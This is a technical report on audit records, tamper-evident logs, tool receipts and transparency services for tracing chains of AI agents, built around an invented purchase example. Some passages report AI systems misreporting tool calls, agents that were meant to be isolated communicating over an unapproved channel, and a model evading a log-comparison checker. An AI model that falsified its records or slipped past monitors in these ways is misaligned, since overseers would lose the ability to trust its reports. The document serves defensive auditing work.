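# Observability for chains of AI agents: audit records, trace baggage, context tokens and artifact transfer

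## What has to be reconstructed when agents pass work along?

In software engineering, observability is how well people can work out what a running system is doing from its output, chiefly logs, measurements and traces of requests. This is harder with AI agents. A one-sentence instruction from a person can lead an agent to call a tool, start a second agent, exchange files with a third at another company and spend money. Each system keeps its own log, if it keeps one, and nobody holds a log of the whole. Anyone who later wants to know what happened, and on whose authority, has to piece it together from records that different parties wrote for different purposes.

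Much of the technical work on this problem consists of Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. A draft is valid for six months at most, and its authors can change or replace it at any time. It is evidence that some engineers have proposed a design, but not that companies use it.

### Agents, invocations and trust domains

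An agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions, such as calling tools or other agents, and then carries them out. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, June 2026 draft) describes this process as a loop. The agent passes the available context to the model, the model's output selects a tool, the agent calls that tool, and the result goes back into the context. The loop repeats until the model's output or the agent's own logic ends it. The draft treats the agent as a kind of workload, which *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines as software executing for a specific purpose.

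An invocation is one call by an agent to a tool, a service or another agent. A tool may itself be another agent, as Kasselman and colleagues point out, so the caller's operator cannot always tell which of these the caller has invoked. The chain can therefore be longer than the person who started it knows.

Source code is also less useful for investigating agents than for investigating ordinary software. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) observe in *Agent-Native Applications* that programmers write a conventional application's logic in advance, so its code and workflow rules largely bound what it can do. An investigator can read these and rule out most sequences of events. An agent determines the sequence while it runs, so investigators need a record of the run to reconstruct what happened.

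The rest of this report uses an invented example. Ana asks her firm's purchasing agent, P, to buy a part for at most €5,000. P starts a research agent, R, from the same firm. P then asks a supplier's agent, S, for a quote, and S returns the file quote.pdf. P calls a payment tool and pays €4,800. Meanwhile, P is also handling a separate order for Ana's colleague Ben.

P makes at least three invocations for Ana: it starts R, sends the request to S and calls the payment tool. Delegation, by contrast, is a grant of authority to an agent by a person, a service or another agent. Ana delegates to P the authority to spend up to €5,000, and P might give R the much narrower authority to search but not to pay. P's request to S is an invocation without delegation, because S acts for the supplier and needs no authority from Ana to quote a price.

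The request to S also leaves Ana's trust domain, the set of systems under one administration that accept the same issuer of identities. The IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2026), an earlier version of the draft by Salowey and his co-authors, describes a trust domain as systems that share security controls and policies, and recommends naming each one after its organisation's internet domain. P and R might then belong to buyer.example and S to supplier.example. An agent's identifier is unique only within its trust domain, the supplier has no existing reason to accept credentials that Ana's firm issued, and neither firm can read the other's logs.

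### Four questions about one payment

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a consumer case of the same problem. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. The user cannot show which of the three agents was at fault, and so has no good basis for demanding a refund. The draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. Its second version is dated 7 September 2026 and expires in March 2027.

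Suppose that Ana's finance department queries the €4,800. It first needs to know which tool P called, for what amount, to which payee and with what result. Ordinary logs often omit some of these details. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that a typical entry records that a payment took place but does not connect it to anyone's intent or approval. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the system kept the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, if P's log omits amounts, nobody can tell from it whether P stayed under €5,000.

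An investigator next has to reconstruct what led to the payment, which is difficult because P's calls for Ana's and Ben's orders interleave. If P received quotes for both within the same minute and paid a few seconds later, the investigator can't tell from the payment time which order it was for. They need an identifier that starts with Ana's request and accompanies every call that follows from it. This would link the payment to her request and the calls before it, but the investigator still wouldn't know why the model chose this supplier.

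A payment can clearly belong to Ana's order and still lack her authority. For example, she may have withdrawn the order an hour before P paid, or raised her €4,000 limit only afterwards. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a procurement agent that manages orders over days or weeks, during which approvals and company policy change. They conclude that an audit has to treat authority as varying over time and recover what was in force at the time of each action.

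Finally, the reconstruction has to cover the data that crossed between the firms. It should show whether the quote.pdf in the buyer's archive is the file S sent, and also what P told S. If P's message mentioned Ana's ceiling of €5,000, a quote of €4,800 looks much less like a market price.

| Question | In Ana's purchase | Mechanism meant to supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What was done? | Which tool did P call, for what amount and payee, and did the payment succeed? | Audit record: a stored entry on one invocation |
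| What led to it? | Did the payment belong to Ana's order or to Ben's, and which calls came before it? | Trace with baggage: identifiers that link the operations of one request, and unsigned key-value pairs that travel with it |
| On whose authority? | Had Ana allowed P to spend this much, and did the permission still hold? | Context token: a signed data object with claims about who acts and for whom |
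| What data crossed between the firms? | Which quote.pdf did S send, and what did P disclose in asking for it? | Artifact digest and provenance: a fingerprint of the file and an account of its origin |

Nian and colleagues start from a slightly different list: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Compliance has no row in the table because an auditor judges it from the evidence in the rows. The paper's example shows why good evidence of one kind cannot replace another. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, B uses a third-party add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A began the task or that the add-on was chosen during the run. The auditor can therefore identify B as the last agent to handle the data but cannot trace the task back to A.

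It is also unclear who should make two firms' records fit together. *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards and gaps in agent identity, calls for both sides to keep records that agree and refer to each other whenever an agent delegates across a corporate boundary. It reports that no single standard for this has been widely adopted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the task to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. That works when all the agents are within one organization. In Ana's purchase, her firm coordinates P and R, the supplier runs S, and nobody coordinates all three, so the two firms would have to arrange this themselves, by contract or by a common standard.

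### Hashes, signatures and tokens

The mechanisms in the table depend on a few cryptographic tools. A cryptographic hash function turns a sequence of bytes of any length into a fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, even the smallest change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 digest. If P's firm records the digest of quote.pdf on arrival, anyone can check years later whether a file contains the same bytes. Saving the document again, even without changing a word, will normally change the digest. A digest also doesn't show who computed it, so someone who can swap the file and edit the record can replace the recorded digest too.

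A signer uses a secret private key to compute a digital signature over the data. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. If the supplier signs quote.pdf, Ana's firm cannot alter the price without invalidating the signature, and the supplier cannot easily deny signing the file unless it claims that someone stole its key. The signature does not make the contents true, since S can validly sign a quote for a part that the supplier does not stock.

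A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. The sender computes the code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. This protects the two parties against outsiders but not against each other, since anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one. If the two firms protected quote.pdf with a shared key and later presented versions with different prices, each with a valid code, an arbitrator could not tell from the codes which firm had made which version.

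Context tokens often take the form of a JSON Web Token, or JWT, a format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined as an IETF standard. JSON is a plain-text notation for names and values. In its usual form a JWT has three parts with full stops between them. The header names the cryptographic algorithm. The claims are statements, normally about one subject. The last part, which people call the signature, protects the other two. A token for Ana's purchase might contain these claims:

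```
{
  "iss": "auth.buyer.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "payments.buyer.example",
  "exp": 1796144400,
  "jti": "tok-ana-001"
}
```

Here "iss" identifies the issuer and "sub" the subject. "aud" identifies the intended recipient, and any other system that processes the token must reject it. "exp" is the time from which the token is no longer valid, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 17:00 UTC on 1 December 2026). "jti" is a unique identifier that helps a recipient notice when someone presents the same token twice. The standard makes all five claims optional, so each application must decide which to require. None of the five identifies P or includes the €5,000 limit, so a token needs further claims to establish authority.

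The parts of an ordinary signed token are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains the token can read its claims. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015) allows the part called the signature to be either a digital signature or a MAC, and the worked example in the JWT standard by Jones and colleagues uses a MAC. A firm that keeps tokens as evidence for a dispute should check the algorithm in the header to see which they use before relying on them.

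### Debugging and proof

A developer at Ana's firm who wants to find out why P chose this supplier works from data that the firm's own systems recorded, so she has little reason to suspect deceit. Prompts, timings, failed calls and retries are all useful to her, and a gap in the log is a nuisance. The supplier, an outside auditor or a court must consider that the firm may have edited the same log before handing it over, or that P may never have logged a call that would reflect badly on the firm.

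Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own records provide useful operating data but cannot alone give a third party non-repudiation, meaning evidence that its author cannot credibly deny. They propose linking the records of all parties through a shared context. Nian and colleagues also separate observability from auditability, which requires a system to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine compliance and responsibility. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which grades the independence of audits, identifies faults that replacing the auditor would not expose. An operator's later rewriting of its own log, for example, can be exposed only by better evidence, such as a log with an outside witness.

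A teaching case constructed in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference. A firm's policy allows its agent to email an attachment to an outsider only if a signed-in person has first approved a grant for that recipient and that file. For one email, three records agree. The agent's log names a grant, the authorization server (the system that issues permissions) logged a person's approval of it at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and file hash. For another email, the agent's log holds a confirmation from its own chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the authorization server's log shows no grant. A developer could reasonably assume from the confirmation that the user clicked "yes", but an auditor cannot accept it as an approval under this policy, because the agent's own interface wrote it and nothing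 ties it to a grant. Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy, if the server's log is complete.

Zhao's model treats the server and the gateway as independent because other teams run them. That is reasonable for checking whether one team's agent behaved properly, but it would not satisfy Ana's supplier, because all three logs come from one company with an interest in the outcome. A record's independence depends on who has to believe it. In a dispute between the two firms, the useful evidence is whatever the other side signed or an outsider witnessed.

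Producing such evidence takes effort that not every call justifies. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave their two stronger safeguards optional: attestation, which is verifiable evidence about the software or environment that produced a record, and a transparency log, which is an append-only register that issues proofs of registration. Ana's grant, the payment and quote.pdf are the obvious candidates for these safeguards. R's searches can probably stay in an ordinary log, though a firm that decides this is guessing what any later dispute will concern. Nian and colleagues observe that an investigator cannot recreate evidence that no system captured.

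## What goes into the audit record of one call, and who writes it?

When P pays the supplier, several components could write the audit record, including P itself, the software that runs P and the payment tool. The component that writes it is called the recorder. These components have access to different facts, and some have more reason than others to leave things out.

### The fields of a usable record

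A record of the payment might look like this:

```
{
  "event": "evt-204",
  "parent": "evt-201",
  "caller": "agent-p.buyer.example",
  "tool": "payments.buyer.example/pay",
  "args": {"amount_eur": 4800, "payee": "supplier.example"},
  "input_sha256": "7c1e...",
  "output_sha256": "b90a...",
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:03:22Z",
  "outcome": "success",
  "token": "tok-ana-001"
}
```

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
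|---|---|
| Caller | Did P make this payment, or did R? |
| Called tool | Did P pay, or only ask for a price? |
| Input digest | Is the request that the firm now produces the one P sent? |
| Output digest | Is this the confirmation that the tool returned? |
| Time | Did Ana's permission hold at that moment? |
| Outcome | Did the money move, or did the tool refuse? |
| Parent event | Did the payment follow from Ana's order or from Ben's? |
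| Authorising token | Which grant did P rely on? |

The digests identify the request and the response without storing either, so the amount cannot be read from them. If the firm has deleted the original request, its digest no longer helps to establish the amount. The example therefore also records the amount and payee in readable form. Standards work does not yet cover such details. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with *AI Identity Management System*. Zhao points out that the new draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

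The recorder also needs a fixed way of turning a request into bytes before hashing it. JSON allows field names in any order, so two programs can write the same payment differently and get different digests. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a design for recording agents' tool calls, sorts the names before hashing. Its records also have separate fields for whether a tool ran and whether it succeeded, which matters when a call fails. If P's connection drops just after it sends the payment request, P's side can't tell whether the money moved. The correct entry is "unknown", and a second attempt might pay twice.

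Compliance guidance surveyed in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) calls for writing the record when the event happens, not reconstructing it when the whole job ends. Suppose P paid more than Ana's €4,000 limit and she raised the limit afterwards. A record assembled a week later from the current settings would wrongly show the payment as within the limit. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions and recording the decisions, avoids this error by copying the policy's fingerprint from the entry it made at the time of the decision.

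In addition to these fields, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes logging the instruction behind each call, the rule that allowed it and the state of the delegation chain at that moment. It also proposes linking each result to the later decisions that relied on it, though it warns that these links take the most resources to record and search.

### A receipt that the model cannot forge

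Language models sometimes report tool calls that never happened, or misstate what a tool returned. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tries to catch this by taking the record out of the model's hands. The model only requests a tool call. The runtime, the program that passes text to and from the model, carries out the call and writes a receipt. The receipt has an identifier, the tool's name, digests of the input and output, a count of results, some extracted facts, the time and the duration. The runtime then computes a message authentication code over part of it:

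```
code = HMAC-SHA256(key, id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp)
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard way to build such a code from the SHA-256 hash function. The runtime keeps the key and gives the model only the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. When the model writes its answer, it labels each claim with its source and cites a receipt where it has one. A checking program looks up the receipt, verifies the code and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts. If P claims it found three quotes and the receipt shows one, the program flags the claim. If P cites a search that never ran, no valid receipt exists, and P cannot make one without the key.

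Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the code, but the printed formula covers neither the count nor the extracted facts. If an implementation followed the formula exactly, someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count unnoticed, unless the original output survived for comparison. The receipt also has no fields for the caller, the parent event or the authorising token, so it could help show that the payment tool ran, but not for whom.

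Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed agent responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. 600 were accurate, and 1,200 contained one of six kinds of planted falsehood, with 200 cases of each kind. The system detected 91% of the falsehoods, wrongly flagged 4% of the accurate responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative, a classifier trained on features of the response, detected 68% and wrongly flagged 10%. The system's detection rate ranged from 94.2% for invented tool calls to 78.4% for invented web sources. The six rates average about 87%, which seems inconsistent with the overall 91% because every kind has the same number of cases. Oddly, a simple lookup also missed nearly 6% of the invented calls. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

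These results concern a model that makes mistakes inside an honest system. The code doesn't protect against the firm that runs the system, because the firm holds the key and can compute a valid code for any receipt at any later date. If the firm shared the key with the supplier, the supplier could make receipts too, so the code is evidence only to someone who already trusts everyone who holds the key. *Epistemic Guard* instead uses public-key signatures, which the supplier can check without being able to make them, but if Ana's firm holds the private key, it can still sign a false receipt.

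### Five possible recorders

| Recorder | What it can capture | How its record can be wrong | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | P's stated reasons and the plans it rejected | The model invents, omits or misdescribes a call | Whatever P does not report |
| Its runtime | Every call that the runtime carries out for P, with arguments and results | A bug drops entries, or the operator edits them | Work inside other agents, and programs that a tool starts |
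| A gateway, a component on the path between agents and tools | Calls that pass through it | It assigns a call to the wrong user of a shared account | Calls that take another route |
| The called service | The request as it arrived, and the service's response | The service lies or colludes with the operator | Calls to services that issue no records |
| An operating-system observer | Programs, files and network connections on one machine | An investigator links a program to the wrong call | Very brief events, and everything on other machines |

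An agent's own account is the only one of these that can include its reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. If P wrote that it preferred this supplier for its delivery time, the finance department would have something to check, but the entry would not prove that delivery time caused P's choice.

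The runtime is better placed to record actions, but it can record only those it carries out. Basu notes that when an agent performs a long web task on its own, the runtime may not control the agent's internal calls, and then it cannot issue receipts for them. Likewise, P's runtime can record the quote that S returned, but not how S arrived at the price.

A gateway's log can reveal omissions in the runtime's log. In Zhao's teaching case, an agent log with a valid signature lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Because the gateway's log doesn't show who sent the fourth email, Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. A gateway helps only if agents cannot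 bypass it, so the firm would have to block every other network route to the payment tool.

Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that the called service should write the record, because the service observes the call directly and is not controlled by the agent's operator. The proposed protocol, Sello, is meant for agents that run on someone else's infrastructure. If a vendor hosted P for Ana's firm, the signed token that P presents would contain the firm's public encryption key. A service that accepts the token would write a receipt with the result, the time, and digests of the input and output. The service would encrypt the receipt with the firm's key, sign it with the service's own key, and publish it in a public transparency log. Ana's firm could then find and decrypt the receipt without relying on P or the vendor.

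Figuera acknowledges that a service can collude with the operator, that an agent which makes no call leaves no receipt, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. In Ana's purchase, the payment tool also belongs to her own firm, so its receipt would not convince the supplier. A bank's receipt would be more convincing. The supplier's copy of P's quote request would be useful evidence of what P disclosed when used against the supplier, but weak evidence in the supplier's favour.

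### Comparing two accounts of the same run

There is now evidence, as well as argument, for putting the recorder outside the runtime. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. In all sixteen, only the runtime (which they call the harness) wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept an append-only log that the runtime itself wrote. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework whose record an outsider could check.

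They then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent. A hash chain links entries so that later edits can be detected. In 14 runs they made aider omit the model's reply from the record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had written the false record before anything could protect it.

An unmodified program, SWE-agent, also left gaps in its records. When the model requested several tool calls in one reply, or one call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The records contained nothing false and appeared complete. If P's runtime did the same, the finance department would never learn that the model had first asked for two payments in one message.

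Careful reading does not reliably reveal such gaps. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records by removing, rewriting or adding one entry in each, and gave the altered and original versions to different readers. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and flagged 10%. The models were much better at diagnosing what had gone wrong in a run, with 74% to 91% of faults named correctly, but a convincing diagnosis does not show that the record is complete.

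Keeping a second record worked. The researchers logged every message between the runtime and the model, every program started and every file changed in a ledger that the runtime could not write to. A script compared the two records, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions by the runtime and entries found only in the runtime's record as inventions or rewrites. In the cleanest test, for which the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, the script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It reported missing calls in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls.

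In an earlier test, the script found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. After they added more exceptions, it flagged one unaltered record. A model that knew the rules also evaded the script by inserting a copy of a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. All 35 such attempts passed until the researchers allowed each sentence in the ledger to match only once.

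The ledger also helped because it covered more than the model's messages. In 14 runs, the researchers set the runtime to change a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the record received the result, so the message log also showed a pass. But the operating system had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

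The ledger belongs to the operator, who could rewrite it. For 708 model calls, the researchers retrieved the copies that the model's provider had stored, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. Ana's firm could use such copies as independent evidence of what P's model requested, but not of whether the payment went through. The experiments covered five runtimes and fourteen short software tasks, all under one operator, so they provide little evidence about error rates in a long purchase involving two firms.

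### Checking what an agent reports against the machine

Even together, a runtime and a gateway record only the channels they have been set up to record. If P left R a note in a shared folder, neither would log it as a message between agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. Records of approved channels alone would have been incomplete.

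Monitoring the operating system can reveal some of this activity without relying on the agent's software to report it. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) compares such observations with an application's spans, the timed entries it writes about its own operations. A span might record that R ran a command to download a price list, but that doesn't prove that the command ran or that it contacted only the address in the span. Operating system data can show that a program started and connected to a second address, but not which agent wanted it to.

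Joining the two by time alone is risky when several agents work at once, since it can attribute P's actions to R. ExecWeave looks for programs that match the reported command within a short window, three seconds by default. If it finds exactly one, it links that program to the command and marks the link as an inference, not proof of cause. If it finds several, it makes no link. This worked in constructed tests when the competing programs were all visible. But when the tests removed the true program from the data and left one similar program, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong one.

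Its portable version is prone to such omissions because it checks the machine only at intervals. Wong and Chen tested this by running short-lived programs. Programs that lasted about 16 milliseconds appeared in the record in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every 500 milliseconds. Programs that lasted about half a second appeared in all 30 trials, even at the slower setting. A missing entry in this kind of record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

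The observation also increased running time, by a median of 62% on the longest of three test workloads and 409% on the shortest. All three made heavy use of files and extra programs. A Linux version that follows individual system calls can attribute file and network activity to particular programs, but the paper does not compare its overhead under controlled conditions. The test with real agents was a single run with four model requests. No version can observe the supplier's machines, so for S the buyer's firm would see only the connection and the reply.

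### How audit records differ from debugging data

The same event can feed both a firm's audit trail and the spans and logs it collects for its developers, but the two need different rules.

Developers usually want to know how a system behaves in general, so they can save money by keeping only a sample of traces. If Ana's firm kept one trace in a hundred, it would still learn how long payments normally take, but it would probably have discarded the trace of Ana's payment. An audit recorder has to keep a record of every call of the kinds that matter.

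Losing an audit record is also more serious than losing debugging data. Software that collects debugging data often drops entries when it is overloaded so that the main application can keep running. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that a shared ledger silently lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. For a €4,800 payment, it would be safer for the runtime to store a record of the intended call first, refuse to pay if that fails, and add the outcome afterwards. The payment tool then can't work when the recorder is down, and few firms would accept the same restriction on every search R makes.

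Developers rarely need last year's traces, but a dispute over a purchase can begin long after the part arrives. In Zhao's case, the agent's entry for another email names no grant, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The auditor cannot conclude that nobody approved the email, because the missing log might have held the approval. The law may also set a minimum. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a firm could log a great deal and still lack the record it needs.

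Full prompts and tool results help with debugging, but keeping them can do harm because they can contain passwords, customer data and source code. By default, Wong and Chen's system stores only metadata from the agent frameworks it connects to, not message content. An audit record needs the amount and payee in full, but a digest may be enough for the rest if the firm keeps the original under tighter control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting retention and access according to each reader's role. For example, Ana's firm might give its developers access to P's full prompts for a month, and give its auditors access for several years to the payment record and the policy in force at the time. The supplier would receive only the entries about its own quote and payment.

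## How can altered or missing records be detected?

Once the finance department asks about the €4,800, whoever configured P may be tempted to change or remove an entry in its log. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which the hash stored with each record depends on all the records before it. The idea is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

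### Four records in a chain

The hash of record number i is:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), i, record_i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value that everyone knows. Suppose P's runtime stores four records of Ana's purchase, each with its hash:

```
record_1: P accepts Ana's order, limit €5,000   h_1 = H(h_0, 1, record_1)
record_2: P starts R                            h_2 = H(h_1, 2, record_2)
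record_3: P receives quote.pdf, price €4,800    h_3 = H(h_2, 3, record_3)
record_4: P pays the supplier €4,800            h_4 = H(h_3, 4, record_4)
```

To check the log, an auditor starts from h_0, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. The result depends on how someone has tampered with the log:

| Tampering | What the chain alone reveals | What a copy of h_4 held elsewhere adds |
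|---|---|---|
| Edit the price in record 3 | Record 3 no longer matches h_3 | Nothing needed |
| Delete record 2 | The numbers jump from 1 to 3, and h_3 does not follow from h_1 | Nothing needed |
| Delete record 4 | Nothing: records 1 to 3 still match their hashes | The log ends at h_3 instead of h_4 |
| Edit record 3, then recompute h_3 and h_4 | Nothing: the new chain is valid | The new final hash differs from the copy |

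Someone who edits record 3 could also replace h_3, but then record 4 would fail the check, because the runtime computed h_4 from the old h_3. To hide the edit, they have to recompute every hash from h_3 onward. This is easy for anyone who can write to the whole log, since the formula contains no secret. On its own, the chain detects accidental changes, careless edits and edits by people who can change only some of the entries.

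The copy of h_4 must be made before the tampering and kept out of the editor's reach. A mismatch proves that the log has changed, but not which record changed or what it used to contain. The copy also can't reveal changes to records added after it was made. If the firm copied h_3 at 14:00 and P paid at 14:03, someone could delete the payment record at 14:10 and the log would still match the copy. The firm could easily keep a copy with the supplier by having P include its latest hash in every message to S. The firm should sign the hash so that neither side can later dispute its value.

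A secret key in the formula would stop anyone without the key from rewriting the chain. *NovaFabric* also cites a design by Schneier and Kelsey that prevents an intruder who takes over a machine from secretly altering entries made before the break-in. These measures protect Ana's firm against intruders, but they do not protect the supplier if the firm keeps the keys and alters the records itself.

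### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Kodathala (2026) applies this formula to agents in *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, allows or refuses each tool call, and adds every decision to a hash chain. A checking function recomputes the chain and reports the first break, distinguishing a missing number from a wrong link or an altered record. Another function returns the latest hash so the operator can store it elsewhere. Kodathala acknowledges that without that copy, someone with full access to the database could rewrite the whole log unnoticed, and that the gateway cannot make the copy by itself.

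Most of the paper's experiments test the gateway's decisions rather than its log. When Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 language models, the fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of them. The gateway blocked every dangerous call that the models did attempt, with a delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala notes that this was inevitable because the policy denied those tools to the caller. The log passed software tests with edits and deletions, according to the paper. Those tests suggest the code works, but they don't measure how well the log would withstand a determined insider. The gateway normally gives only a verdict and leaves the runtime to make the call, so its entry for Ana's purchase would show that P had permission to pay, but not that the money moved.

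Privacy law can require a firm to erase personal data, but deleting a record breaks the hash chain. In aiAuthZ, each record's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content, while the encrypted content sits in separate columns that the hash does not cover. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the content, marks the record as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. The record stays, so all the hashes still match. If the supplier later produces its own copy of an erased message, an auditor can compare it with the digest.

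The digest that remains after text is erased can reveal the text if it was short or predictable. If the text was only a phone number, for instance, someone could hash every possible number until one matched. The system could prevent this by adding a random value to the text before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the text.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes destroying encryption keys instead. A master secret generates a key for each batch of records, and the batch key generates a key for each event. Ana's firm could therefore give an auditor the keys to three events without exposing the rest of the batch. Destroying one event's key does not erase the event, because the batch key can regenerate that key, so the design requires the firm to destroy or replace the batch key. But by the paper's own formula, the master secret can regenerate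 the batch key too. A firm that kept the master secret could undo the erasure as long as it still had the encrypted data. The paper does not claim that its method satisfies European privacy law. According to the paper, compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining metadata to a person.

### Proving one record out of a million

Ana's firm might want to prove to the supplier that its log contains the payment without handing over the rest of the log. A simple hash chain is awkward for this. To connect the payment to a hash that the firm published a week later, the supplier would need every record in between, including orders from its competitors. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs:

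```
              root = H(e, f)
             /              \
       e = H(a, b)      f = H(c, d)
        /      \         /      \
       a        b       c        d
    record_1 record_2 record_3 record_4
```

Here a to d are the hashes of the four records. To prove that record 4 is in the tree, the firm gives the supplier the record and an inclusion proof, which here consists of the hashes c and e. The supplier hashes record 4 to get d, combines it with c to get f, and combines f with e to get the root. If the result matches a root that the supplier already had, record 4 was in the log when the firm computed that root. The supplier learns nothing about the other records except the two hashes.

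A proof stays tiny compared with the log because doubling the number of records adds only one hash to it. A tree with 20 levels of pairing can hold 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A log of 80 million needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such trees to records of agents' actions at the operating-system level, cites a larger figure of 3 KB for a log of that size, taken from an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach.

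The tree can also show that the firm has only added records to the log. Suppose the supplier keeps the root above and the log grows to seven records. The old root is now the left half of the new tree, so the firm needs to send only one more hash, which covers records 5 to 7. The supplier combines it with the old root and gets the new root only if the first four records are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) calls this a consistency proof and gives an upper limit on its length, which is 21 hashes for a log of a million records. It also puts one byte in front of records and a different byte in front of intermediate hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate hash as a record.

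### Transparency logs and SCITT

A proof from a Merkle tree is only as reliable as the root it is checked against. If Ana's firm maintains the tree, it could show one root to the supplier and another to its auditor. In a transparency log, an outside operator maintains the tree and signs its roots. The best-known transparency logs record the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, so a website's owner can watch for certificates they never requested.

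An outside operator can also cheat, by showing different clients inconsistent versions of the log. Laurie and colleagues warn of this risk and conclude that clients have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Two signed roots with different values for the same number of entries would prove that the operator had cheated, but only if someone compared them.

The IETF has extended this approach beyond certificates in an architecture called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe how someone registers a signed statement with a transparency service. In Ana's purchase, it might work like this:

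1. The supplier signs a statement that quote.pdf, with a certain digest, is its quote. The statement identifies the supplier as issuer and the quote as subject.
2. The supplier sends the statement to the service. It can leave out the quote itself, because the architecture allows a statement about a digest.
3. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its published registration policy and adds it to the log.
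4. The service returns a receipt, which the supplier attaches to the statement and sends to Ana's firm.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt's format. The receipt contains the size of the tree, the statement's position in it, the inclusion proof and the service's signature. Ana's firm recomputes the root from the statement and the proof, then checks the signature on that root. It can do this offline and years later if it has the service's public key.

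Receipts can also leak information. Steele and colleagues note that the recipient can learn from the tree size how many entries the log held at the time. If Ana's firm registered only its payments in a log of its own, the supplier could see from each receipt how many payments the firm had made.

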